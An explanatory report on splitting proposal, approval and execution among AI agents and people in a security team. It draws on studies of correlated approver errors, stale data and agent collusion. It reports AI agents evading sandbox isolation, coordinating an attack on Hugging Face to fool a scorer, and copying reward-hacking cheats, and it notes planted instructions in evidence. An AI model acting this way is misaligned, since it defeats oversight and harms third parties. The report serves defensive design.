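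The researchers built 2,880 scenarios from 48 kinds of task in scheduling, data pipelines, storage and access management, and made some of the views out of date or incomplete. Each proposal had to pass two checks. In the first, Qwen3-4B always read A′. In the second, either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, a model from another developer, read either A′ or B. This two-by-two design separates the effect of the model from the effect of the source. The table gives the share of 849 unsafe proposals that passed both checks.

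| Second check | Same source (A′) | Independent source (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing only the source reduced false approvals by 40.9 percentage points, while changing only the model reduced them by 11.3. Other studies also found only a small benefit from changing model family. Zheng and colleagues also replaced the models with simple rules designed to make independent errors. Two different sets of rules still approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals when they shared a source, but only 22.8% when one of them read B. Most of the problem therefore came from the data rather than these particular models.

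Using Phi-4-mini for the second check reduced unsafe actions but also blocked many good proposals. When Qwen3-4B did both checks and read B in the second, 14.7% of all proposals led to unsafe actions and 45.3% led to tasks completed safely. With Phi-4-mini doing the second check, those shares fell to 10.1% and 27.5%. For a security team, many of the tasks left uncompleted would leave intruders in place.

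### When better evidence does not help

An independent source helps only if it is right when the shared source is wrong. The next table gives false approval rates for two of the faults tested in the experiment.

| Fault | Same model and source | Different model only | Independent source only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ out of date | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| Every source degraded | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

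When one model did both checks, the independent source reduced false approvals by about 82 points if only the shared data was out of date, but by only seven if every source was degraded. The last column still shows an improvement when every source was degraded, but Phi-4-mini refused 63% of good proposals when it read B, so general caution may explain much of that improvement.

The approver also has to understand the evidence. The source effect did not appear in an outside check with 240 questions about company finances. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 20% of the wrong answers when it read a correct table and 17% when it read a corrupted one.

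All the models in the study were small enough to run on one laptop, and the researchers chose how often each fault occurred. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of a real security team's error rates. The ranking of the remedies is more likely to hold for real teams, at least where the approver is competent.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) found that clean evidence made an even larger difference with larger hosted models. Tao and Yin corrupted the results that data-analysis tools returned but left the underlying tables intact. In one test, a model reviewed work based on corrupted results. It reached the right answer in 47 of 48 attempts when given clean evidence, and in none of 48 when its new evidence was corrupted in the same way.

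The gate was still needed when the proposer had the independent evidence. Zheng and colleagues let agents reconsider 192 unsafe proposals after reading that evidence, and 69.8% of the proposals were still unsafe.

They also built a controller that chose which checks to run, based partly on how old the data was and whether each source seemed healthy. It reduced unsafe actions to 1.9% of tasks and referred 31.4% to a person. But when they left one type of fault out of its training, the unsafe rate reached as much as 26%. They assumed that people always decide safely, which is doubtful because Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

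### When the facts change after approval

An approver can read the right source and judge correctly, yet still authorise harm because the facts change before the action runs. Suppose that at 2:05 a.m. the approver confirms that one of the 40 servers handles no payments. At 2:07 another machine fails, and the payment system moves to the server the approver checked. At 2:08 the executor isolates that server, and payments stop. Single-use approvals and digests would not prevent this, because the executor carried out exactly the approved request.

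*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* describes a 2026 demonstration with live agents. One session read a protected file and asked to change it. While that request was pending, a second session obtained approval and saved a newer version. When approval for the first request arrived, the software rechecked the requester, the file's location, the type of operation and the permissions. It did not check which version the first session had read, so it overwrote the newer version.

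Zheng and colleagues tested the same problem on a working database. Their test had 216 episodes, and in 36 of them a separate program changed the data after the gate's last check but before the action. The gates that relied only on models' judgements each allowed the same 12 unsafe actions in those episodes. Reading an independent source made no difference, because the gate had read both sources before the data changed.

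The remedy is to check the conditions inside the same transaction as the action. A transaction is a group of steps that a database treats as one:

1. The database stops other programs from writing.
2. It rechecks the conditions, such as whether the approval still stands.
3. If they all hold, it makes the change. If any has failed, it changes nothing.
4. It lets other programs write again.

No other program can change the database between steps 2 and 3. The protection covers only the conditions the database checks, as the results for the 36 episodes show.

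| Check before the action | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| Models' judgements only | 12 |
| Some conditions, checked before the transaction | 16 |
| The same conditions, checked inside the transaction | 9 |
| All conditions, checked inside the transaction | 0 |

The models did better than the early check, which covered only some conditions, partly because they refused many tasks. The nine unsafe actions in the third row involved conditions that the check did not cover, such as a revoked approval. Checking every condition inside the transaction prevented unsafe actions in all 216 episodes, and 81% of tasks finished safely. This check took milliseconds, while two models took about six seconds on the researchers' laptop.

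These counts do not show how common the problem is, because the researchers forced the change to happen at the worst moment. With random delays of up to 50 milliseconds, the change came between the check and the action in four of 20 episodes, and three of those led to unsafe actions. The whole test used one local database and one program making competing changes.

The choice of conditions also affects how often the system blocks good actions. A simple check might refuse to act if a record's version number has changed. Zheng, Long and Yao (2026) point out in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* that harmless edits also change the version number. The executor in the 2 a.m. case should check whether the server now handles payments and ignore a corrected spelling in its description.

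Isolating a server is harder to protect than changing a database, because the approval, the payment system and the isolation tool may all be in different systems. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) suggests turning the approval into a reservation that the target system uses up in the same step as the change. It also warns against checking the parts of an approval separately. One approval might still be in force but rest on old facts, while another rests on current facts but has been revoked. Software that checks each condition separately could combine the first approval's status with the second's facts and accept the result, although neither approval is valid.

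Many security products may offer no such reservation. In that case, the executor can reread the most important facts just before acting, which shortens the gap but does not close it.

A different error can occur when the isolation tool acts but its reply is lost. The executor may then repeat the request and isolate a server that someone has since reconnected. Zheng and colleagues gave each request an identifier so that the database could recognise a repeat and return the original reply. None of their 96 repeated requests caused a second change.

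### What the 2 a.m. approver should read

Suppose the proposer wants to isolate the 40 servers because security software on one of them raised an alert. The approver needs records that would look different if the administrator were running a planned migration.

*Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a company's main database stops answering. The database may have crashed, in which case a backup copy should take over, or it may be working normally behind a broken network connection, in which case a takeover would leave two databases accepting conflicting changes. Any number of agents can agree that the database is silent without knowing why. He and Yu's system therefore counts independent routes of evidence instead of agents, and allows an action only if it is safe under every explanation the evidence has not ruled out.

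For the stolen credential, three kinds of record would help:

| Record | What the approver should look for | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the login service's own log | A device the administrator has used before, or a recent password reset | An intruder who steals an open session can look like the administrator |
| Network: traffic records from firewalls | Connections to all 40 servers, and data leaving for unfamiliar addresses | A migration also moves a lot of data |
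| Change: maintenance tickets | Work on these servers tonight that a second person approved before the login | An intruder using the administrator's account could write a ticket |

A ticket that someone else approved days earlier is probably the best evidence of a real migration, as long as the intruder could not have altered it. If the records conflict, the on-call analyst can phone the administrator using the number in the staff directory.

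Demanding strong evidence can also prevent a necessary response. In He and Yu's pilot of 40 cases, strict checks blocked every unsafe action, but they also blocked the repair in all 19 cases that needed one. An approver with incomplete evidence should therefore be able to request another record or allow a smaller step, such as isolating five servers.

### Two feeds with one origin

Records from different products may repeat the same alert. The login service might raise an account's risk score because the endpoint software reported a theft, and the ticketing system might open an incident for the same reason. An approver that reads all three could mistake one sensor's error for three separate warnings.

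*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that one cannot generally tell from reports alone whether they share an origin. Separate observations can produce identical reports, and one observation can produce very different ones. Bara also measured how overconfident a system becomes when it treats reports about the same document as independent. With one report, the system's estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports, it did so 26% of the time.

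Each record should therefore include its original source and the time of the observation, as Zheng and colleagues recommend, and the approver should count records from the same original source as one piece of evidence. A security team can look for hidden dependencies between feeds by switching off the endpoint feed during an exercise and checking which other feeds lose information.

Fixed rules should check the source and age of the evidence. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) prepared 27 sets of network evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a substituted record or were out of date. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while rules about source and age rejected them all. In another test, two OpenAI models accepted all 24 files with visible defects, such as a summary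 presented as a router's raw output.

Rules of this kind cannot detect false data from a source. An intruder who controls a router can make it send a false report that is recent and correctly labelled. At least one of the approver's records should therefore come from a system that the suspect account cannot change.

### Seeing the proposer's reasoning and other approvers' votes

An approver needs to know what the proposer wants to do and which facts the proposal relies on, but a persuasive explanation could distort the approver's judgement. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that AI judges changed their verdicts on identical summaries in response to cues about confidence and length. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier for a similar reason. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) goes further and proposes that a verifier decide on its evidence before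 it sees the work.

Tao and Yin's results give this approach some support. After a tool returned one corrupted result, a second attempt that had not seen the first answer succeeded on essentially all of 118 tasks, while a check that had seen that answer succeeded on 90%. But the two also had different instructions, and they tied on a set of 20 tasks that people scored, so the advantage may not come from hiding the answer.

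The approver could gather its own evidence and record a provisional decision before reading the proposer's explanation. Hiding the explanation permanently would waste anything useful the proposer had noticed, such as a maintenance ticket that the approver missed. The approver can look up the ticket itself, but the explanation alone should not turn a refusal into an approval.

The evidence is stronger for keeping approvers' opinions apart. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked groups of agents to identify which part of a system had caused a failure. Each agent wrote an assessment and then voted privately. In one version, agents saw only their own assessments before voting, and in another they first read everyone's.

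The largest effect appeared in a simulated trading firm with 12 agents:

| Model | Correct after separate assessments | Correct after shared assessments |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 67% | 54% |

Sharing caused herding, in which the agents converged on one answer whether or not it was right. The firm's data contained a harmless oddity, financial results dated after the day of the simulation, and most agents mentioned it. After reading about it repeatedly, many agents still voted for the real culprit but also named the analyst responsible for those results. That analyst got enough votes to displace the culprit. Approvers in the 2 a.m. case might similarly give too much weight to the unfamiliar hosting provider because everyone else had mentioned it.

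Letting the agents question one another made their votes more varied, but accuracy in the trading firm was still 17 to 35 points lower than with separate assessments. The questioning also required processing four to six times as much text.

In the study's other two settings, a rehabilitation clinic and a collection of general failures, sharing assessments had no significant effect on accuracy. But unanimous votes became more common in every setting and with every model, so agreement became weaker evidence that the group was right. The agents' task also differed from approval, because they were explaining past failures and could blame several parts at once, while an approver usually has to say yes or no. Even so, approval software can hide each vote until every approver has voted, with little effort.

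## Can agents meant to check each other act together?

Hiding approvers' votes from one another achieves little if the agents can communicate in some other way. Apart from honest mistakes that happen to coincide, a proposer and an approver can fail together through:

- **Coordination:** the agents exchange messages and work towards a shared goal.
- **Copying:** one agent breaks a rule, and another sees this and does the same without any agreement between them.
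- **A common cause:** one thing subverts both agents, such as hidden instructions that both read, a supplier that both depend on, or an administrator who controls both.

Agents can come to act together in different ways, and each way needs its own remedy. Cutting off messages between two agents, for example, does not stop an administrator from rewriting the instructions of both.

### The July 2026 incident

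In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated sandbox. Some tasks were impossible, and an agent stuck on one of them left a request for help on an internal service that supplied software packages to all the agents. Others soon found it and began posting too.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over the next five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR inferred that their main motive was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Of 100 agents that joined during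 the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. The agents expected it to check how they had obtained their answers, but METR understands that OpenAI's scorer never did this.

The agents had separate tasks and scores, so an agent often got no direct benefit from helping another. Some still ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results would help the group. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Giving an approver its own goal or score therefore looks like a weak substitute for a human colleague's separate interests, because the approver may still put a peer's request first.

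The agents developed their own approval process, in which one agent announced a plan and others could veto it. Everyone with a veto belonged to the group that stood to gain from the plan. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes action and went ahead when nobody replied. Ethical concerns raised through this process did once stop the group from emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access. But most agents went along with the attack, even though many recognised that it was outside their task.

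About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so using two models did not prevent cooperation. Both models came from OpenAI, so the incident provides no evidence about models from different developers.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows how hard it was to restore the separation. Agents had been leaving each other notes on the service since May, using a credential OpenAI had given them all. On 27 June staff noticed the improvised message board but let the test continue. After the agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages.

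On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode. The two groups did not need to run at the same time, so wiping shared storage between runs is as important as blocking messages. Instances are separate only if none can read anything that another can write, and a company has to test this for itself.

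The incident is a poor guide to how often defensive agents would collude, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards and the research model's training had rewarded persistence and teamwork. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The incident does show that the assumption of isolation can fail for hundreds of agents at once, and their work was much closer to a security team's than the work in most experiments.

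METR's own investigation had a separation problem, because it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and some of the attacking agents had run on that model. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make the deception clear. A second AI analyst cited the other agents' approval as a reason for less concern. Shared training may not be the cause, since any model might be swayed by the transcripts it reads. But an auditor should not count one agent's approval as evidence that another behaved properly.

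### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents can also break a rule together without exchanging plans. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to satisfy the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly.

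In the team experiments, agents could read a record of the code their teammates had submitted. Software usually marked each entry as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it did not. These rates come from several experiments, all with the same OpenAI model:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
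| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The last row is the most relevant to approvers. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Rejecting the cheats gave little protection because later agents could still see working code in the record that passed the faulty test, while every honest attempt failed it.

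The reviewer and the workers ran on the same model, which recognised almost every cheat when reviewing but often copied the cheat when its job was to pass the test. This is encouraging for separating the roles, even on one model. But separation protects against copying only if proposers can't study what the approver has refused. A company could keep refused requests in the auditor's log and out of the records that proposers read. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats would work, but has not run that experiment.

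Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

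An agent's memory of earlier problems also affects whether it cheats. In another experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated. Starting a new session for each security incident would probably remove most of this effect, but a proposer and an approver could still influence each other through shared notes.

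Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that in another study an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a developer's name does not reliably predict whether a model will copy cheats.

Every task involved programming, and honest work could never pass. A defensive agent usually has an honest way to succeed, which should make copying less likely. But the pressure to copy might be similar if a company judged its agents by how many alerts they closed. Suppose one agent discovers that the policy gate passes any isolation request that mentions a second sensor. Other agents that can read the approved request might start mentioning a second sensor in their own requests, whether or not one exists.

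### When every agent leaves safety to another

Splitting a task can make it less safe even if nobody breaks a rule, because each party may treat the overall result as somebody else's concern. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model.

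One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Nobody could achieve both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' software caught about 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's software did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

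On the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they had noticed. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. They explained less of the gap on the news task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried several remedies:

| Change to the team | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work, with or without a focus on safety | Did not close the gap |
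| Every programmer is responsible for overall safety | Did not close the gap |
| A group chat | Partial improvement with two models |
| A written document setting out the safety requirements | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer is the safety lead and may change any file | Effective with three of the five models |
| The safety lead and the document together | Reached the single agents' level of safety |

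The combination also worked best on the news task, although one model's teams still fell 8 points short of a single agent. In another experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious projects. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command made Claude Opus 4.1 teams' proposals more ethical than a single agent's.

The study used only Claude models, and another model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. But the choice the agents faced resembled one that security teams face, between stopping an intruder and keeping services running. In the 2 a.m. case, an approver could review 40 isolation requests one at a time and find each reasonable, without anyone asking whether the company could still operate with all 40 servers offline.

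A named owner for safety would have to ask that question. However, the successful safety lead could change any part of the system, and segregation of duties exists to prevent such a concentration of power. A security team could instead let the owner stop any action and read every record, without giving the owner credentials to run anything. The study did not test this weaker role, but it did test a rule that programmers must report safety concerns to the manager. That rule did not close the gap, so an owner who only waits for reports will probably not be enough. The owner should test the whole response, for example by running an exercise to check that the company can still take payments after its agents have acted.

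### One supplier or one administrator

An attacker who controls something that both agents depend on can compromise them together. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over the proposer and, independently, a 1% chance of taking over the approver. The chance of taking over both is 0.01%. If one engineer administers both agents, and the attacker has a 0.5% chance of stealing that engineer's account, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.5%. Giving the agents different administrators would reduce that risk much more than strengthening either agent, which would barely change it.

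Shared suppliers can create the same weakness. According to OpenAI, agents in the July incident replaced a trusted piece of software in the shared service's storage with a version they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement, but a workload that requested the trusted version could have received it. If a proposer and an approver install software from the same store, one tampered package could compromise both, even if their models come from different developers.

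To find such dependencies, a company can list who supplies each agent's model, software, hosting and login service, and who can change each of them. Any supplier or person listed for both agents could cause both to fail. Removing every shared dependency would be expensive, and a small company will probably keep a single cloud host. It can at least keep the approver's software on a version that someone has checked, so that a bad update does not reach both agents at once. OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs several independent controls, because attackers may target the controls themselves.

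Hidden instructions can influence both the proposer and the approver with little effort from an attacker, because text planted in one log can reach the approver through the proposer's summary even if the approver never reads that log.

### How much communication to allow

Cutting off all communication between agents would make them worse at responding to attacks, because an approver that cannot ask questions has to guess or refuse. OpenAI argues that messages between agents are not harmful in themselves, and it trains its models to divide up work through an official collaboration tool.

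Communication can also spread honest behaviour. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and two after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the record already marked the cheat as accepted, with 82% of warned agents cheating, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. A defensive agent that notices something wrong therefore needs a way to warn others before the approver decides.

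The proposer and the approver don't need an open chat. Agents that investigate an incident together can talk freely, provided the company counts them all as one party. The policy gate could carry and record messages between that party and the approver, limited to a few set types: a request, a question from a fixed list, a reference to a record, a warning and a decision. If the approver asks whether a server handles payments, the proposer can reply with the number of an inventory record, which the approver looks up itself. The exchange might add only a few seconds.

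The typed messages are useful only if there is no easier route around them. Before deployment, someone who runs neither agent could leave a harmless marker everywhere the proposer can write, including ticket comments, file names and software caches, and check whether the approver can read it. OpenAI's agents found a new route the day after testing resumed, so the check should be repeated whenever a shared system changes.

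## What would the split look like in one security team?

Suppose the company in the 2 a.m. case has 1,500 employees, 300 servers and a security team of nine. It gets about 100 alerts a day, the median in a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners reported in *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026). Enterprises in another survey, reported by CIO Dive, received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated only 37% of them. Suppose also that the company's alerts lead to 1,000 high-impact proposals a year, or about three a day.

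### Who does what

| Role | Who fills it | Credentials | Evidence it reads | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | A Claude model | Read-only access, and the right to submit requests | Alerts and endpoint records | The rules, the approver's instructions, the log |
| Policy gate | Ordinary software | A key for signing approvals | The typed request, the server inventory, the number of actions so far | Its own rules |
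| AI approver | A GPT model | Read-only access, and the right to vote | The login service's log, firewall records, maintenance tickets | The rules, the proposer's evidence, its own instructions |
| Human approver | The on-call analyst | A phishing-resistant login to the approval system | The same records as the AI approver, and the staff directory | The rules, either agent's instructions |
| Executor | Ordinary software | Short-lived credentials for the security tools | The approved request and the target's current state | The request or its approval |
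| Auditor | An internal auditor outside the security team | Read-only access to a separate copy of the log | The log and the security tools' own records | Any live system |
| Policy owner | The head of security, with the IT risk manager's signature | The right to publish rules, but not to run actions | Audit reports and test results | Any rule without the other signature, the log |

The two model families are only examples, and the team should choose a pair by testing the models together. Different engineers administer the two agents, and neither can edit the gate's rules.

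The second signature prevents the head of security from raising a limit alone during a stressful night. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement, in which one person drafts a policy, two others sign it, and the agents have no write access to where it is stored.

Approval covers only what the proposer asks to do. If the proposer wrongly dismisses an alert, no request reaches either approver and the intruder stays inside. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested this risk in a simulated environment modelled on Google's. A language model that sorted alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31–44% of the attacks.

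The company therefore uses a fixed rule to send its most serious alerts to an analyst, whatever the proposer concludes. In Canale's complete system, a similar rule sent 80% of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's assessment, and the model dismissed none of the remaining 25. It dismissed four attacks in a later set of simulations, so the auditor should also reopen a sample of dismissed alerts.

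### Which approval each action needs

AI approval requires only the AI approver's vote, while human approval requires votes from both the AI approver and the on-call analyst. Every action must also pass the gate.

| Action | Approval | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | Act first | Five per incident, reconnected after four hours unless a person objects |
| Block an account on protected machines | Act first | Three accounts per incident, for one hour |
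| Disable an ordinary employee's account | AI approval | Ten per incident |
| Quarantine a file | AI approval | 20 machines, with a saved copy |
| Isolate ordinary servers | AI approval | Five per incident |
| Isolate more servers, or any that the business cannot run without | Human approval | The exact servers in the request |
| Disable an administrator's account | Human approval | Never the last working administrator |
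| Replace a secret key that live services use | Human approval | One service at a time |
| Wipe a device | Two people | One device per approval |
| Delete logs or backups, or change an administrator's role | Two people | No agent can run these, even in an emergency |

Published designs divide duties in similar ways. In *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a second agent checks reversible containment, and only a person can authorise irreversible changes to the network. Microsoft Defender can contain devices and accounts automatically, but only with detectors that Microsoft says are right at least 99% of the time in production. A company should check that figure against its own records before relying on it.

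An act-first rule is in effect a standing approval. AWS advises limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable.

Limits matter even when each action seems harmless. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker can trigger automatic containment to lock a company out of its own systems. In a test reported in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez imitated an attack across several accounts on a network with 18, and Defender disabled all of them, including the domain administrator's. Nobody could then use the domain, the system that manages the network's accounts. Under the limits above, the agent could have blocked three accounts before it needed approval.

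The company also keeps two sealed administrator accounts that are excluded from all automatic actions. Microsoft discourages such exclusions because an attacker who takes over an excluded account escapes containment, so any use of either account alerts the head of security.

Every automatic action carries a visible label. In a real incident that Enriquez studied, Defender's containment spread across several devices, and analysts who didn't know its cause mistook it for a widening attack.

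### The 2 a.m. incident, minute by minute

In this run, an intruder has stolen the administrator's credential. The times are assumptions.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | Security software raises an alert about the login, and the proposer starts gathering evidence. |
| 2:02 | The proposer asks to block the account on protected machines, disable it, and isolate 40 servers. The gate allows the block, and the executor applies it. |
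| 2:03 | The other two requests need human approval. The gate saves the evidence and calls the on-call analyst. Meanwhile, it invites the proposer to name five ordinary servers for immediate isolation. |
| 2:04 | The AI approver finds no maintenance ticket that anyone approved before tonight. Firewall records show that the account failed to connect to six of the 40 servers. The approver votes to isolate the five urgent servers, disable the account, and isolate the other 29 that the account reached. |
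| 2:05 | The executor confirms that none of the five now handles payments, then isolates them. |
| 2:12 | The analyst has logged in and read the records. She phones the administrator on the number in the staff directory. |
| 2:15 | The administrator says he was asleep. The analyst votes to disable the account and isolate 27 of the 29 servers. She keeps two payment servers online while a colleague examines them. |
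| 2:16 | The gate compares the votes, and the executor carries out the steps that both approvers accepted. |
| 9:00 | The auditor compares the log with the isolation tool's own records. |

The two minutes before the first block are realistic. Microsoft describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a workstation 128 seconds after detecting the attack. The decision took 102 of those seconds and the isolation took 12. However, the user may have opened the malicious file up to 53 minutes before Defender detected anything, so faster approval would have cut little from the total time the attacker had.

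In the 2 a.m. case, the intruder can move freely for two minutes. The account is then blocked on protected machines, but the intruder may have left another way into the 29 servers that stay online until 2:16. This intruder has already reached a second machine, so CrowdStrike's 29-minute average for that step offers little reassurance.

Suppose instead that the administrator is running a migration and forgot to file a ticket. He says so at 2:15. The analyst refuses the remaining steps and has the executor reconnect the five servers and remove the block. The false alarm interrupts the migration for about 14 minutes and takes five servers offline for 11, but it doesn't lock out the person who knows how to restore them. If he doesn't answer the phone, the analyst can keep the account blocked and isolate the servers in small groups, checking each group for signs of theft.

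The proposer has to give evidence for each server separately, which is how the six failed connections came to light. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) found that this kind of mistake was common among four leading models from late 2025. Each faced 40 simulated incidents with misleading instructions planted in the evidence. Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the incidents. The models had checked trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. Newer models may be more careful, but a rule in the gate can require that check from any model.

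### A year's figures

The estimates below assume that 50 of the company's 1,000 high-impact proposals are wrong, and that each approver passes 10% of wrong proposals and refuses 5% of right ones. The joint-error formula gives the number of wrong proposals that pass. The estimates of refusals also assume that approvers' false denials overlap as much as their false approvals.

| Approvals required | Wrong actions that pass | Right actions refused |
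|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 48 |
| Two, same model family (*ρ* = 0.36) | 2.1 | 76 |
| Two, different families (*ρ* = 0.26) | 1.7 | 81 |
| Two, independent errors (*ρ* = 0) | 0.5 | 93 |

If the two approvers never refused the same right action, the last column would reach its maximum of 95.

Requiring a second approver from another family stops about three more wrong actions a year and blocks about 33 more right ones, or ten right actions blocked for each wrong one stopped. The ratio is the same for a pair from one family, because a higher correlation reduces both numbers by the same proportion.

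Ignoring the delay it adds, a second approver is therefore worthwhile if taking a wrong action does more than ten times as much harm as blocking a right one. In the earlier comparison, that ratio was 20 for disabling the main login service and 0.25 for isolating a laptop.

The 5% error rate may be too low. When Canale simulated automatic containment, the system took about 16 actions a day, of which two were wrong. Under a stricter policy, it took 14, of which 1.3 were wrong. If one in eight of the company's proposals were wrong, as under Canale's looser policy, a single approver would pass about 12 wrong actions a year, and two approvers from different families would pass about four. Adding the second approver would then cause fewer than four extra refusals for each extra wrong action stopped, so a second approver is more valuable when the proposer is less reliable.

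In the same simulations, human review of every alert contained 32 attacks, compared with 17 for automatic containment. But the median time to containment was 28.7 minutes with human review and 8.9 minutes without it, and analysts had to do 76 reviews a day. The company's analysts would review at most about three high-impact requests a day, so they would have a better chance of reading each one properly.

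The correlation for the company's own approvers could differ considerably from 0.26. Kohli found correlations from 0.16 to 0.60 between pairs of AI judges. At those values, between 1.2 and 3.2 wrong actions would pass each year. Nobody has measured the correlation between an attentive analyst and an AI approver on defensive actions.

### When an approver fails, disagrees or disappears

**If the AI approver is down,** the gate records a missing answer, retries once after 30 seconds, and then sends the request to the on-call analyst. If the analyst doesn't answer, the gate calls a second person and then uses the emergency access process. It never substitutes another copy of the proposer's model, because that would remove the separation of duties, possibly during an outage that an attacker caused. The act-first actions continue because they need only the gate. With about three requests a day,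 the team could manage without the AI approver for some time, though perhaps not during a large attack.

If the gate fails, the executor runs nothing. Two people together can then use the sealed administrator accounts, and the auditor reviews whatever they did.

**If the approvers disagree,** the action doesn't run, and the gate allows a smaller step from the table if one exists. A second analyst then examines both approvers' evidence and decides. The proposer can submit one revised request per incident, and only with new evidence.

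If every proposal went to two approvers from different families, they would disagree about 73 times a year under the yearly assumptions, or about six times a month. About 67 of these disagreements would be over right actions and only seven over wrong ones. The second analyst could easily get into the habit of approving everything, so she should record which evidence settled each case.

**A supplier withdraws a model.** The company keeps a model from a third family in reserve. It votes on the same requests as the AI approver, but the gate ignores its votes. If the supplier gives notice, the team can judge the replacement on months of results. If the supplier gives no notice, an analyst must approve every action marked "AI approval" until the replacement has passed the tests below. The same applies if the proposer's model is withdrawn and the obvious replacement comes from the approver's family.

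A supplier can also change a model without withdrawing it. Jing warns that the behaviour of hosted models may change without notice, so the team repeats its tests every month even if it has changed nothing itself.

### A version for a team of three

A team of three can keep the parts of the design that take little work. The fixed rules, the separate executor and the external copy of the log matter most, so a small team should give up the AI approver before any of these.

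The agent may isolate one workstation or block one account without approval. QNET's small security team relies on Defender in a similar way for the first five minutes of a serious incident. Any larger action by the agent needs approval from whoever is on call, including actions that would need only AI approval in the larger company. Some of these actions will wait too long at night.

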